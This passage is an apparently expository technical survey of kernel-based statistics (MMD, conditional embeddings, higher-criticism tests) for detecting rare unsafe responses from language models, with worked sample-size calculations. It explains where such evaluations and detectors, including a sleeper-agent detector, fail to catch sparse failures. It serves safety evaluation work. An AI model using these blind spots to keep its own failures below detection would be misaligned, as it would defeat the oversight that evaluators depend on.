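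To use the prompt-matching kernel, an evaluator needs the same prompts for the model and the reference, and at least two responses per prompt from each. Two are needed because ‖δₓ‖² includes the average similarity of two independent responses to the same prompt. Audits of models served over an API have used this kernel. It requires no assumption about how prompts are related, so it cannot use those relations. It treats twenty paraphrases of one dangerous request as twenty unrelated prompts, and the evaluator must collect enough responses to each.

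Prompts need not count equally. Moskvichev, Chau and Sejdinovic (2026), in *Measuring Differences between Conditional Distributions using Kernel Embeddings*, arrange the existing distances in a family that they call the conditional maximum mean discrepancy (CMMD). Its members differ in how much weight they give to common inputs. Level 2 is the distance between embeddings of pairs. Level 1 averages the squared distance at each input according to how often the input occurs. Level 0 compares the whole mappings from inputs to embeddings and ignores frequency. For a finite list of prompts with frequencies w(x) and the prompt-matching kernel, the squared distance at level s is

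Σₓ w(x)ˢ ‖δₓ‖².

Model D's squared distance from the safe reference is therefore 2 at level 0, 0.02 at level 1 and 0.0002 at level 2.

The choice of level can change which model looks best when inputs occur with unequal frequencies. Moskvichev and colleagues give an example with two possible outcomes and three inputs, which occur 30%, 60% and 10% of the time. Three candidate models approximate the true outcome probabilities. Candidate 1 is off by 10 percentage points on every input. Candidate 2 is off by 10 points on the first input and 20 on the rarest. Candidate 3 is off by 30 points on the rarest input and exactly right on the other two.

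| Squared CMMD | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 | 0.06 | 0.020 | 0.0092 |
| Candidate 2 | 0.10 | 0.014 | 0.0026 |
| Candidate 3 | 0.18 | 0.018 | 0.0018 |

A different candidate ranks best at each level. Level 2 favors the one whose whole error falls on the rarest input, which is the wrong choice for anyone looking for tail failures. Moskvichev and colleagues recommend level 0 when differences matter at every input. But in their simulations with 100 samples, the lowest levels had the most statistical power in one setting, while level 0 had the least in another.

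They also tried the prompt-matching kernel on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with the digit as the input and the image as the output. One source drew all digits equally often, while the other drew low digits more often. When both drew images of each digit at random, the tests reported a difference in close to 5% of 200 trials, which was the intended false-alarm rate. When the second source drew brighter images more often, the detection rate approached 100% as the samples grew, with no visible difference between the three levels. The method can therefore tell a change in outputs from a change in the mix of inputs, which would be useful for comparing evaluations that weight their prompts differently. But MNIST has only ten inputs with thousands of images each, and a general shift towards brightness is much easier to detect than one faulty prompt among thousands.

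### Borrowing from similar prompts

An evaluator who can collect only one response per prompt can use an h that gives related prompts a similarity between 0 and 1, such as a Gaussian kernel on vectors that represent the prompts. The responses to one prompt then contribute to the comparison on related prompts.

Glaser, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel-Based Evaluation of Conditional Biological Sequence Models*, developed this approach for models that generate biological sequences. Their augmented conditional MMD (ACMMD) compares real pairs of inputs and outputs with pairs in which the model has supplied the output. For each input xᵢ, the evaluator needs one real output yᵢ and one generated output zᵢ. The estimate of the squared distance is the average, over all pairs of different inputs, of

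h(xᵢ, xⱼ) [k(yᵢ, yⱼ) + k(zᵢ, zⱼ) − k(yᵢ, zⱼ) − k(zᵢ, yⱼ)].

This estimate is right on average even though the evaluator samples the model only once per input. If both kernels are universal, which is somewhat stronger than characteristic, the true distance is zero only when the model is correct on practically every input. The estimate uses only pairs of different inputs, so every term would be zero with the prompt-matching kernel and no repeated prompts.

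Glaser and colleagues applied the ACMMD to ProteinMPNN, a widely used model that takes a protein's three-dimensional structure and proposes amino acid sequences likely to fold into it. They selected 17,540 known structures and computed the kernels from the vectors produced by two pretrained neural networks, one for structures and one for sequences. On samples of 5,000 proteins, with a sampling temperature of 1.0, the squared distance was 0.0916, and the test rejected the hypothesis that the model fits the data (p < 0.01). The fit improved at lower temperatures and was best at 0.4, above the range of 0.1 to 0.3 suggested in the model's documentation.

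The researchers then repeated the comparison within individual protein families, because the overall distance could not show which kinds of structure the model handled badly. The fit varied by family, and immunoglobulins, which include antibodies, had the best fit at low temperatures. But Glaser and colleagues warn that most of an immunoglobulin is a regular framework, while antibody engineers care mostly about a few irregular loops, which the model might still get wrong. Safety evaluators face the same difficulty when a long refusal has a dangerous paragraph in the middle.

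A safety evaluation also lacks the real outputs that protein databases provide. The evaluator would have to supply a reference response for every prompt, perhaps from an earlier model whose responses people have checked.

The drawback of a soft h is that it separates C and D less clearly. D differs from the safe reference on only one prompt, so its squared distance from the reference is 0.0002 for any h that gives a prompt a similarity of 1 to itself. C differs slightly and in the same direction on all prompts, so its squared distance is 0.0002 times the average similarity between prompts, or 0.000101 if any two different prompts have a similarity of 0.5. D's squared distance is then about twice C's, compared with a hundred times C's under the prompt-matching kernel.

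### Estimating the embedding at each prompt

The ACMMD is a single number. An evaluator who wants to know where a model misbehaves can estimate a conditional mean embedding, which is the embedding μₓ treated as a function of the prompt x. Dhanakshirur, Laumann and colleagues (2023), in *A continuous Structural Intervention Distance to compare Causal Graphs*, describe the estimation as a regression problem. From n prompts and responses, the evaluator looks for the function F that minimises

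(1/n) Σᵢ ‖k(yᵢ,·) − F(xᵢ)‖² + λ‖F‖².

The first part rewards F for being close to the feature of each observed response. The second penalises functions that change abruptly between similar prompts, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is a weighted sum of the observed features,

μ̂ₓ = Σᵢ βᵢ(x) k(yᵢ,·), with β(x) = (H + nλI)⁻¹ hₓ,

where H is the table of similarities between the n prompts, I is the identity matrix, and hₓ lists their similarities to x. With two such functions, one for the model and one for the reference, the evaluator can compute an MMD at any prompt, including one that nobody has tested.

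This estimate can hide a failure confined to one prompt. Suppose an evaluator collects one response from D on each of the 100 prompts, gives any two different prompts a similarity of 0.5, and sets λ to 0.1, a value Moskvichev and colleagues use in several experiments with 100 samples. At D's bad prompt, the true embedding is k(0,·), but the estimate is about 0.06·k(0,·) + 0.78·k(1,·), so a prompt on which D always fails would look almost entirely safe. With λ at 0.001, the weight on failure rises to 0.83, but each estimate depends mostly on a single response. C has a 37% chance of producing exactly one failure in such a run, and its data would then look just like D's.

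Most applications of conditional mean embeddings need this regression because, as Moskvichev and colleagues note, researchers usually don't observe many outcomes for the same input. For example, a patient with a particular medical history receives a treatment once. An evaluator can sample a language model's responses to the same prompt as many times as the budget allows, so repeated sampling can replace the smoothing. If each prompt has several responses, the evaluator can also average their features before the regression. This shrinks H to one row per prompt and makes it faster to invert, since inversion takes time proportional to the cube of its size.

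Smoothing helps when related prompts fail together. If a model has a 5% failure rate on each of 20 questions about one toxin, sampling one response to each will produce about one failure, and the regression can apply that evidence to the whole group. The CMMD framework formally assumes that the expected value of any function in k's space, as a function of the prompt, lies in h's space and is somewhat smoother than a typical member of it. Moskvichev and colleagues concede that this may be hard to check in practice. The assumption is least plausible for jailbreaks, where a small change in wording may turn a refusal into compliance.

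The assumption may be easier to accept for the difference between two models than for either model alone. Two versions of a model might both behave erratically from prompt to prompt, while the difference between them varies smoothly. Moskvichev and colleagues propose an estimator that fits the difference directly. They tested it on two simulated relationships that shared a rapidly oscillating part and differed by a simple curve. The kernel was too simple to reproduce either relationship, but it could reproduce the difference. Over 100 trials, their estimator had a lower error than fitting the two relationships separately. An update that made the model fail on one prompt but didn't affect similar prompts would not meet the assumption.

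A test that declares where two models differ needs similar assumptions. In *A Kernel Conditional Two-Sample Test*, Massiani, Fiedler and colleagues (2025) explain that no useful test can control its false-alarm rate for every possible pair of conditional distributions, because its results would have to extend to inputs with no data. Their test marks the inputs where the two embeddings differ and limits the probability of any false mark, provided the true functions belong to a class specified in advance. Each new input can depend on earlier results, as when a tester reads one response before writing the next prompt. However, the guarantees depend on quantities that users can't observe, so in practice Massiani and colleagues set the thresholds by heuristic resampling. An evaluator who has a fixed list of prompts and many responses to each can avoid extrapolating by running an ordinary two-sample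 test on each prompt and correcting for the number of tests.

### A second kernel over the embeddings

The remaining approach treats each prompt's embedding as a single data point and applies another kernel to those points. *Two-stage sampled learning theory on distributions* (Szabó, Gretton and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the idea with medical patients. Each patient is treated as a distribution, known only through a few blood tests, and the aim is to predict a health indicator from that distribution. In a safety evaluation, prompts correspond to patients and responses to blood tests. The same method could learn from labels attached to whole groups of responses.

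The inputs are m groups of responses, a kernel k for responses, and a second kernel K for embeddings. Averaging K over the prompts gives a second-level embedding,

M = (1/m) Σₓ K(μₓ, ·),

which represents a distribution of distributions. The simplest K is the inner product ⟨μₓ, μₓ'⟩, which equals the average similarity between the responses to one prompt and the responses to another. It is linear, so averaging it returns the pooled embedding and C and D become identical again. Szabó and colleagues list several nonlinear alternatives, including the Gaussian

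K(μₓ, μₓ') = exp(−‖μₓ − μₓ'‖² / (2θ²)),

where θ is a second width. Their theory requires k to be bounded and continuous, and K to be bounded and to change gradually as the embeddings change. Glaser and colleagues use the same Gaussian form to test whether a model's predictions are reliable, meaning that among inputs for which it predicts the same distribution, the real outcomes follow that distribution. They have to sample the model several times per input, because an error in the estimated MMD between two inputs carries over into K.

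With θ at 0.1, the second-level embeddings of C and D are clearly different, with a squared distance of 0.02 between them. But C's squared distance from the safe reference is 0.02 and D's is only 0.0002, although D has the higher average per-prompt MMD². The cause is the same as for models A and B, one level higher. C differs slightly from the reference on every prompt, whereas D differs completely on only one in a hundred. D is closer to the reference than C at every value of θ.

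As with an ordinary embedding, the evaluator learns more by asking a specific question than by measuring a distance. The value of M at k(0,·), the embedding of a prompt that always fails, is the average similarity between the model's prompts and such a prompt. With θ at 0.1, this value is 0.01 for D and practically zero for C, which is correct because 1% of D's prompts always fail and none of C's do.

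A second-level embedding doesn't require the model and the reference to have answered the same prompts, so an evaluator could use it after replacing a set of prompts that had leaked into training data. But it discards the identity of the prompts. D's value of M would be the same whichever of the 100 prompts was the bad one, so a developer would still need the separate embeddings to find the fault.

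## How small a failure rate a finite evaluation set can reveal

The embeddings and distances so far have mostly been exact, as though the evaluator knew the probability of every possible response. In practice, the evaluator estimates the embedding from a limited number of sampled responses, and a new sample would give a slightly different estimate. Rare failures are detectable only if they move the embedding by clearly more than this sampling error.

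### How far rare failures move the embedding

Let P be the distribution of a model's safe responses and F the distribution of its failures. If a share ε of all responses are failures, the model's overall distribution is Q = (1 − ε)P + εF. An embedding is an average, so the embedding of a mixture is the same mixture of embeddings:

μ_Q = (1 − ε)μ_P + εμ_F.

Subtracting μ_P from both sides gives

μ_Q − μ_P = ε(μ_F − μ_P), and therefore MMD(P, Q) = ε · MMD(P, F).

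Failures shift the embedding by the failure rate times MMD(P, F). If the kernel's values lie between 0 and 1, as the Gaussian kernel's do, MMD(P, F) is at most √2, however harmful the failures are. A failure rate of 0.1% can therefore shift the embedding by at most 0.0014.

The sampling error also has a simple formula. Wolfer and Alquier (2022), in *Variance-Aware Estimation of Kernel Mean Embedding*, note that the expected squared distance between the estimate from n independent responses and the true embedding is

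E‖μ̂ − μ‖² = v/n, where v = E[k(Y, Y)] − E[k(Y, Y')].

With a Gaussian kernel, v is 1 minus the average similarity of two independent responses. If that average is 0.9, as it was for the refusals in earlier examples, v is 0.1. The typical error with 10,000 responses is then √(0.1/10,000), or about 0.003.

Apart from the factor v, the error shrinks as 1/√n. *Minimax Estimation of Kernel Mean Embeddings* (Tolstikhin, Sriperumbudur and Muandet, 2016) proves that no estimator can improve on this rate in general. For a Gaussian kernel and any estimator, there are distributions for which the error exceeds roughly 0.24/√n with a probability of at least a quarter. The rate stays the same even if only distributions with very smooth densities are considered.

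If MMD(P, F) is about 1, a failure rate of 1/√n, or √n failures among n responses, moves the embedding by about as much as an estimation error of 1/√n. About 100 failures in 10,000 responses can therefore go unnoticed, or about 1,000 in a million. A larger evaluation set can reveal a lower failure rate, but more failures can go unnoticed in it.

The constants in the bound also affect how small a failure rate an evaluation can reveal. With v = 0.1 and 10,000 responses, Wolfer and Alquier's bound puts the estimate within about 0.008 of the true embedding with 95% confidence, while an older bound that ignores v gives 0.034. If MMD(P, F) is 1, these distances correspond to about 80 and 340 failures. Wolfer and Alquier also show how to estimate v from the data for kernels like the Gaussian, so an evaluator could publish such a margin of error with the embedding.

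A wider kernel makes v smaller but usually does little to help the evaluator detect rarer failures. For a very wide Gaussian kernel, the squared distance between safe responses and failures shrinks in the same proportion as v, so widening it further does not lower the smallest failure rate the evaluator can detect.

### Insensitivity as a virtue

Statisticians have valued this insensitivity to a few odd observations. Chérief-Abdellatif and Alquier (2021), in *Finite sample properties of parametric MMD estimation*, study fitting a statistical model by choosing the parameters that bring its embedding closest to that of the data. If a share ε of n independent observations comes from some other source, the expected distance between the fitted distribution and the uncontaminated one is at most 4ε + 2/√n. While ε is below about 1/√n, the second term dominates, so the method tolerates about √n outliers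 without losing its usual rate of convergence, which they count as robustness.

By contrast, two observations can ruin a maximum likelihood estimate. Suppose someone fits a uniform distribution between 0 and an unknown upper limit to about a million observations. Nearly all of them lie between 0 and 0.1, but on average two lie between 0.1 and 0.9. Maximum likelihood sets the upper limit at the largest observation, so these two points can push it far above 0.1 even if all the others are ordinary.

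This property is a defect when the two points are recording errors, but the evaluator wants it when they are the only two responses in a million that explain how to make a nerve agent.

### What a two-sample test needs

Comparing 100 failures with 10,000 responses gives only an order-of-magnitude estimate. The two-sample test of Gretton and colleagues gives a more precise figure. The evaluator draws n responses from the model and n from a safe reference, estimates the MMD² between them, and raises an alarm if the estimate exceeds a threshold.

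The threshold depends on how much the estimate varies when both samples come from P. Each estimated embedding has its own random error, and the covariance of the difference between the two errors is 2C/n, where C is the covariance operator of the features. This is the equivalent of a covariance matrix in a space that may have infinitely many dimensions. It has variances λ₁, λ₂, … along its principal axes, and its Hilbert-Schmidt norm is

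h = √(λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

The variances add up to v, so h is never larger than v. For large n the difference is approximately Gaussian. The squared length of a Gaussian vector has a variance of twice the sum of the squares of its variances along the axes, which here is 2 × (2/n)² × h² = 8h²/n². When the model is safe, the corrected MMD² estimate therefore has mean zero and a standard deviation of about 2.83h/n. For a 5% false-alarm rate, the threshold is about 1.645 standard deviations, or 4.65h/n.

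If the model has a failure rate of ε, the estimate is centred on ε² · MMD²(P, F). The evaluator has roughly even odds of an alarm when this equals the threshold, which happens at

n ≈ 4.65h / (ε² · MMD²(P, F)).

The factor of 4.65 applies when many axes contribute to the variation. If one axis dominates, the distribution is skewed and the factor rises to about 5.7. Raising the chance of detection from 50% to 95% at least doubles the required n.

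This example uses h = 0.1, the largest value possible when safe responses have an average similarity of 0.9. It also assumes that failures have an average similarity of 0.1 to safe responses and 0.3 to one another, so MMD²(P, F) = 0.9 − 0.2 + 0.3 = 1. Alternatively, a reliable judge could read responses until finding a failure. The probability of at least one failure among n responses is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, which reaches 95% at about n = 3/ε.

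| Failure rate ε | Responses per side for even odds with the MMD test | Failures among the model's responses | Responses for a 95% chance that a reliable judge sees a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 186 | 9 | 60 |
| 1% | 4,650 | 47 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 465,000 | 465 | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 46,500,000 | 4,650 | 30,000 |

Each time the failure rate falls by a factor of 10, the judge needs 10 times as many responses and the MMD test needs 100 times as many. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the MMD test needs over 400 billion kernel values and still misses the failures half the time.

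This comparison is too favorable to the judge, because real judges make mistakes. For the earlier judge, who catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of safe responses, a failure rate of 0.1% raises the share of flagged responses only from 1% to 1.089%. An evaluator needs about 34,000 responses for an even chance of detecting that rise, or about 68,000 in each sample if they have to estimate the false-alarm rate from a reference sample of the same size. With a fixed false-alarm rate, the smallest failure rate that counting flags can detect also shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n.

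The evaluator can reread the responses the judge flags. Among 3,330 responses, the judge would flag about 33 safe responses and 3 failures, and a person could read all 36 in an afternoon. Rereading removes the false positives, so the 3/ε rule applies again, except that the judge still misses 10% of failures. A large MMD does not give the evaluator a list of responses to check.

### When the √n limit does not apply

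The √n limit comes from averaging over the features of all responses, and methods that target the region where failures fall can detect smaller failure rates. *Supervised Contamination Detection, with Flow Cytometry Application* (Gaucher, Blanchard and Chazal, 2024) studies how to detect a small share of contaminants in a sample when labelled examples of the contaminant exist. It first derives the smallest detectable share when both distributions are known. This share is of order 1/√n if the contaminants resemble what the reference also produces, but of order 1/n if some of them fall in a region the reference never reaches. In the second case, a fixed handful of contaminants is enough however large the sample.

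Their own test divides the space into bins, estimates from labelled data how much more common contaminants are in each bin, and gives the most weight to observations in bins where reference observations are rare. In simulations with two-dimensional data, the smallest share of contaminants it could detect fell almost as fast as 1/n when the two distributions were well separated. For the MMD, that share fell as 1/√n. The MMD did better only when samples were small and the contaminant closely resembled the reference.

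Gaucher and colleagues then looked for specific immune cell types in blood samples, using seven measurements per cell and test samples of 10,000 cells. One type made up about 1% of cells on average, and a version of their test calibrated by resampling detected it more than 75% of the time. The MMD test had low power for this type and for three that were more common. They describe a fast version of the MMD that compares each observation with only a few others and is noisier than the full estimate, so these results may somewhat understate the full MMD's power.

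A safety evaluator with a collection of known dangerous responses has the same advantage as someone with labelled cells. But that advantage disappears for failures unlike any in the collection, and those are the failures that might justify using an embedding at all.

### Similar failures and varied failures

Varied failures are harder to detect with the embedding than similar ones. MMD²(P, F) includes the average similarity between two failures, which is lower when the failures differ more from one another. In feature space, the vectors for varied failures point in many directions and partly cancel when averaged.

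A simplified example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the kernel sorts responses into types, with a similarity of 1 between responses of the same type and 0 otherwise. Safe responses come in K equally common types and failures in J others. Then h is about 1/√K, and MMD²(P, F) is 1/K + 1/J. At a failure rate of 1%, the formula gives these approximate numbers of responses per side:

| | 1 type of failure | 10 types | 100 types |
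|---|---|---|---|
| 100 types of safe response | 4,600 | 42,000 | 231,000 |
| 10,000 types of safe response | 465 | 4,600 | 46,000 |

A judge who recognises all the types still needs only 300 responses, because they all add to one count.

The table also shows that narrowing the kernel, which divides responses into finer types, can either lower or raise the required number. If this splits the safe responses from 100 types into 10,000 but leaves the failures as one type, perhaps because they all contain the same recipe, the required number falls from 4,600 to 465. If it also splits the failures into 100 types, the number rises to 46,000. An evaluator can't predict which will happen without knowing what the failures look like.

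When safe responses are nearly all alike, variety among failures matters less. With an average similarity of 0.9 among safe responses and 0.1 between safe responses and failures, MMD²(P, F) is 1.7 if the failures are identical and still 0.8 if their average similarity to one another is 0.1. Most of that 0.8 comes from the missing refusals. The embedding then mostly shows that the model refuses slightly less often, and contains little information about what it did instead.

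### Failures confined to a few prompts

Pooling all responses makes it hard to detect a prompt that always fails. If one prompt in 300 always fails, the overall failure rate is 0.33%, and with the same h and MMD² as before, a pooled test would need about 42,000 responses per side. The failure rate on that prompt alone is 100%, so an evaluator can instead run a separate two-sample test on each prompt and correct for the number of tests.

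The usual correction, Bonferroni's, divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. With 300 prompts and an overall rate of 5%, a single prompt needs a p-value below 0.05/300 ≈ 0.000167 to count as significant.

A permutation test makes the fewest assumptions. The evaluator pools r responses from the model with r from the reference and splits them into two groups of r in every possible way, which gives (2r)!/(r!)² splits. The p-value is the share of these splits whose MMD is at least as large as that of the original split. Swapping the two groups leaves the MMD unchanged, so at least two splits always match the original value, and the p-value can't be smaller than 2 divided by the number of splits.

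| Responses per side | Possible splits | Smallest possible p-value | Failures needed for significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 252 | 0.0079 | impossible |
| 7 | 3,432 | 0.00058 | impossible |
| 8 | 12,870 | 0.00016 | 8 of 8 |
| 10 | 184,756 | 0.000011 | 9 of 10 |
| 20 | 138 billion | below 0.0000001 | 11 of 20 |

With five responses each from the model and the reference, no prompt can reach significance, even if the model fails all five times and the reference never does. Significance becomes possible with ten responses each, which requires 3,000 responses in total from each.

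The last column assumes a favourable case: the kernel treats all refusals as identical and all failures as identical, and the reference contains no failures. Even then, ten responses per side reveal only prompts that fail almost every time. The number of failures required levels off at 13 for both 50 and 100 responses per side, so detecting a prompt that fails 13% of the time takes about 100 responses per side. Natural variation among refusals raises these numbers.

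Separate tests also do badly when failures are spread thinly across prompts. If every prompt produces a failure 1% of the time, ten responses to one prompt will almost never include two failures, let alone nine. The pooled test suits this case better, so an evaluator who doesn't know how the failures are distributed should run both.

A less strict approach is to use the tests for screening. With five responses per side, the evaluator could flag every prompt that reaches the smallest possible p-value, 0.0079. On average, this would produce at most 2.4 false alarms among 300 safe prompts, and a person could check them by reading the responses. As with the imperfect judge, a little reading would avoid a lot of sampling.

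### Learned kernels

An evaluator can let an algorithm search for regions where the model and the reference differ, instead of choosing a kernel's width in advance. Grosso, Hindupur and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies*, propose SparKer, which uses a few Gaussian kernels, five by default. Training moves the kernels towards places where the inspected data are more or less common than in an anomaly-free reference. The kernels start wide so they can explore, then gradually narrow. They also compete, which discourages them from all settling on the same anomaly.

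In one experiment, Grosso and colleagues asked Llama 3 70B, an open-weight language model from Meta, to generate lines from Dante's *Divine Comedy*. An encoder turned each line into 384 numbers. Samples of 1,000 lines contained between 2% and 20% AI-written lines. When 5% of the lines were AI-written, SparKer detected them nearly every time, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Its power was at least five times that of every alternative they tried, so the MMD test detected the AI-written lines at most about a fifth of the time.

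The result is encouraging, but 5% of 1,000 is 50 lines, more than √1,000 (about 32). The experiment therefore shows that SparKer has a large advantage over the MMD at one sample size, but not that it can overcome the √n limit. The AI-written lines were also unusually alike. Many began with "Poca sapienza è" ("little wisdom is"), a phrase that never appears in Dante's poem, and one of the kernels had settled on these lines. Failures that share a phrase fall in the easy column of the table above.

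Each SparKer kernel also has a location, so an evaluator can read the responses near it. But SparKer needs a clean reference sample and a great deal of training. To calibrate the test, Grosso and colleagues repeated it on 300 resampled sets without anomalies. They also keep the number of kernels small because each additional one can fit chance fluctuations in safe data, which raises the threshold that real failures must pass. Using few kernels limits how many different kinds of failure SparKer can pick out at once.

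### Kernels that grow with severity

A bounded kernel limits the influence of any single response, including a catastrophic one. Suppose a model makes purchases for a company, and one decision in n loses n dollars while the others lose nothing. The average loss is one dollar per decision, whatever n is. But with a Gaussian kernel, the distance between this model's mean embedding and that of a model that never loses money is at most √2/n, which approaches zero as the losses become rarer and larger.

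*Controlling Moments with Kernel Stein Discrepancies* (Kanagawa, Barp and colleagues, 2022) proves a general form of this problem. A kernel Stein discrepancy is an MMD whose kernel incorporates the density of the reference distribution, so it requires no reference sample. The standard versions can fall to zero even though moments such as the variance never approach the right values, because the functions in the kernel's space grow too slowly to account for large observations. The paper proposes a kernel that grows with distance from the origin, at a rate matched to the moment of interest.

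Evaluators can't easily apply the Stein version to text, because it needs the reference's density, up to a constant factor, over numerical vectors. A language model assigns probabilities to strings of words, and these don't directly give a density for the vectors a text encoder produces. For the ordinary MMD, Kanagawa and colleagues cite Modeste and Dombry (2023), which covers sums of a bounded kernel and one that tracks moments. In the purchasing example, an evaluator could add the product of two losses to the Gaussian kernel. The MMD² would then be the Gaussian MMD² plus the squared difference between the average losses.

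A kernel that grows with severity helps only when severity has an open-ended scale, such as money lost or people harmed, because scores between 0 and 1 leave it no room to grow. Even then, it can only magnify failures that are in the sample. If a loss occurs in one of every n decisions on average, a sample of n decisions has about a 37% chance of containing no losses. If it contains one, the estimated average depends almost entirely on that decision.

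### Quantiles and tests for very few failures

Averages dilute rare failures, so another remedy is to replace each function's average with its quantiles, as *Kernel Quantile Embeddings and Associated Probability Metrics* proposes. The distance between two distributions is then the sum of the differences between their quantiles, with adjustable weights for the quantile levels. An evaluator could put most of the weight on the extremes. If a function takes much higher values on failures than on safe responses, a 1% failure rate changes the top 1% of its quantiles by a large amount, but its average by only a hundredth of that amount.

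The method also works with some kernels that are not characteristic, and a fast version needs computation that grows only slightly faster than the number of responses. But the estimated quantiles still have an error of order 1/√n. The proof requires the scores to have a density that never falls below some positive level, which poorly describes the sparse tail where failures would be. The fast version also averages over randomly drawn functions, few of which are likely to single out the failures.

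If the evaluator already has a suitable score, simpler tests can detect failures even when there are fewer than √n of them. *Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures in a Two-Sample Problem* (Huang, 2020) analyses a test called higher criticism for cases where a small share of one sample has unusually high scores. For every possible threshold, the test compares the shares of the two samples that exceed it, divides the difference by its standard error, and keeps the largest result. The standard error is tiny far out in the tail, so a few extra scores there can produce a large result. The older Kolmogorov-Smirnov test also uses the largest difference but doesn't divide by the standard error. Huang shows that it has no power when there are far fewer than √n unusual scores.

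For scores that follow a bell curve, Huang's theory suggests that with 10,000 responses per side and only 10 failures, higher criticism should succeed if the failures score more than about 2.1 standard deviations above ordinary responses. Failures at that threshold would raise the average score by about 0.002 standard deviations, well below its sampling error of 0.014. The theory describes very large samples, so the exact boundary at 10,000 is uncertain.

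Huang also considers an even simpler method, the tail-run test. The evaluator ranks the responses from both samples by score and counts how many at the top come from the model before the first one from the reference. With samples of equal size and no real difference, the chance that the top five all come from the model is about 1 in 32. This test matches the best possible test only when failures are extremely rare, but it is easy to understand and shows which responses caused the alarm.

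Both tests require a score that ranks most failures above nearly all safe responses, such as a judge's rating of danger or similarity to known failures. The score doesn't have to be well calibrated, because the reference sample shows how often safe responses score highly. But it does have to measure the right thing, so these tests, like a judge, can miss kinds of failure that nobody anticipated.

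### The limit set by the number of prompts

The calculations above take the set of prompts as given, but the number of prompts sets a separate limit that no kernel or test statistic can remove. Suppose an evaluator tests 300 prompts drawn at random from some population and sees no failures. If a share q of the prompts in that population always produce failures, the probability that the sample contains none of them is (1 − q)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% at q = 1%. The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence only that at most about 1% of prompts always produce failures. Sampling ten thousand responses to each of the 300 prompts would not lower this bound.

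The figure is worse for prompts that fail only occasionally. A prompt that fails 5% of the time has a 60% chance of producing no failure in ten responses. If all 300 prompts produce ten safe responses each, as many as 2.5% of prompts could still have a 5% failure rate.

The calculation also assumes that the test prompts resemble the prompts users will send. They rarely do, and someone trying to break a model's rules will deliberately search for the bad 1%. To estimate failure rates too small for the test set to reveal, evaluators have to sample more heavily where failures are likely, as importance sampling does, or extrapolate from the responses they have.

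The number of prompts also affects the choice between embeddings and judges. An evaluator with a reliable judge and a budget of 3,000 responses can send 3,000 different prompts once each. If nothing fails, the share of prompts that always fail is at most about 0.1%. Testing each prompt with an embedding requires several responses per prompt. At ten responses each, the same budget covers 300 prompts, and the limit rises to about 1%.

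## Locating failures when responses carry no labels

An embedding can show that a model's responses differ from a reference even if none of them are labelled, but not whether the difference is dangerous, since a harmless change of tone also moves the embedding. To find failures, an evaluator has to supply some information about which differences are bad, such as a set of safe responses, a set of known failures, or a verdict on a whole model.

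### Why safe examples are not enough

Safe responses are easy to collect, so an evaluator could average their vectors and treat any response far from this average as suspect. Zanbaghi and colleagues proposed such a score in 2025 as part of a detector for sleeper agents, models that misbehave only when a hidden trigger appears. Kadadekar (2026) proves in *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* that safe examples alone do not determine whether a greater distance from the average means a less safe response, and measures how the score performs on real data.

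To prove this, suppose every response vector is scaled to length 1, and let the average safe vector have direction e and length a, where a is between 0 and 1. A response's score is its inner product with e, so safe responses have a mean score of a. Unsafe responses have a mean score of b, the component of their average along e. The score ranks the two groups correctly on average only if b is smaller than a. But b can take any value from 0 to 1, because the unsafe average is b·e when a share (1 + b)/2 of unsafe vectors equal e and the rest equal −e. The safe examples are the same in every case, so adding more of them cannot show whether b is smaller than a. With a = 0.8, unsafe responses look less safe on average than safe ones if b = 0.6, but safer if b = 0.9.

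The second case is plausible because safe and unsafe responses to the same prompt share a subject, so their averages point in nearly the same direction, and the less varied group has the longer average. Scoring each response by its inner product with the safe average minus the unsafe average solves the problem. The expected score of safe responses then exceeds that of unsafe responses by the squared length of this difference, which is never negative.

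Kadadekar compared the two scores on three collections of prompts and responses. People had labelled the responses in BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, while a jury of AI models had labelled those used from Aegis 2.0. For the first two, the test used only prompts with both a safe and an unsafe response. Four text encoders supplied the vectors: two small sentence encoders, MiniLM and mpnet, and two sizes of the language model Qwen2.5. The scores were compared by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen safe response scores higher than a randomly chosen unsafe one. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5. Ranges in the table cover the four encoders.

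| What the score uses | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF | Aegis 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe average alone | 0.509–0.545 | 0.457–0.501 | 0.358–0.405 |
| Length of the response alone | 0.529 | 0.595 | 0.554 |
| Safe average minus unsafe average | 0.588–0.622 | 0.668–0.738 | 0.754–0.793 |
| Safe average minus average of an unlabelled pool | 0.581–0.609 | 0.623–0.668 | 0.563–0.710 |
| The same, with a pool that is 5% unsafe | 0.481–0.530 | 0.483–0.533 | 0.460–0.563 |
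| Safe average minus average of a few labelled unsafe responses | 0.571–0.612 | 0.625–0.693 | 0.720–0.791 |

On the human-labelled data, the safe average alone scored 0.457 to 0.545, compared with 0.588 to 0.738 when an unsafe reference was added. On Aegis, the safe average ranked responses in the wrong direction with every encoder. Flipping the sign would have helped there, but an evaluator without labels would not know to do so.

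The fourth and fifth rows test whether unlabelled responses can replace labelled failures. If a share π of a pool is unsafe, the safe average minus the pool's average has the same direction as the safe-minus-unsafe difference but only π times its length. The full pools, which were between 29% and 57% unsafe, worked fairly well. At 5% unsafe, the useful signal was a twentieth of the full difference, while the safe averages of the two samples being compared differed by 0.64 to 1.40 times the full difference, which is at least 12 times the signal. A pool with a failure rate of 0.1% would be far worse.

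Labelled failures were much more efficient. In the last row, 105, 634 and 80 unsafe responses from the three collections were enough to recover most of the ranking. None of these were responses to prompts in the test.

Even the best of these rankings is weak. Kadadekar set cut-offs intended to let through about 5% of unsafe responses. With an unsafe reference, these cut-offs let through 15% to 26% of safe responses on PKU-SafeRLHF and fewer than 10% on BeaverTails. A reviewer who wanted to catch nearly all failures would have to read most of the safe responses too. The scores were also less accurate when fitted on one collection and applied to another, with AUCs between 0.53 and 0.70.

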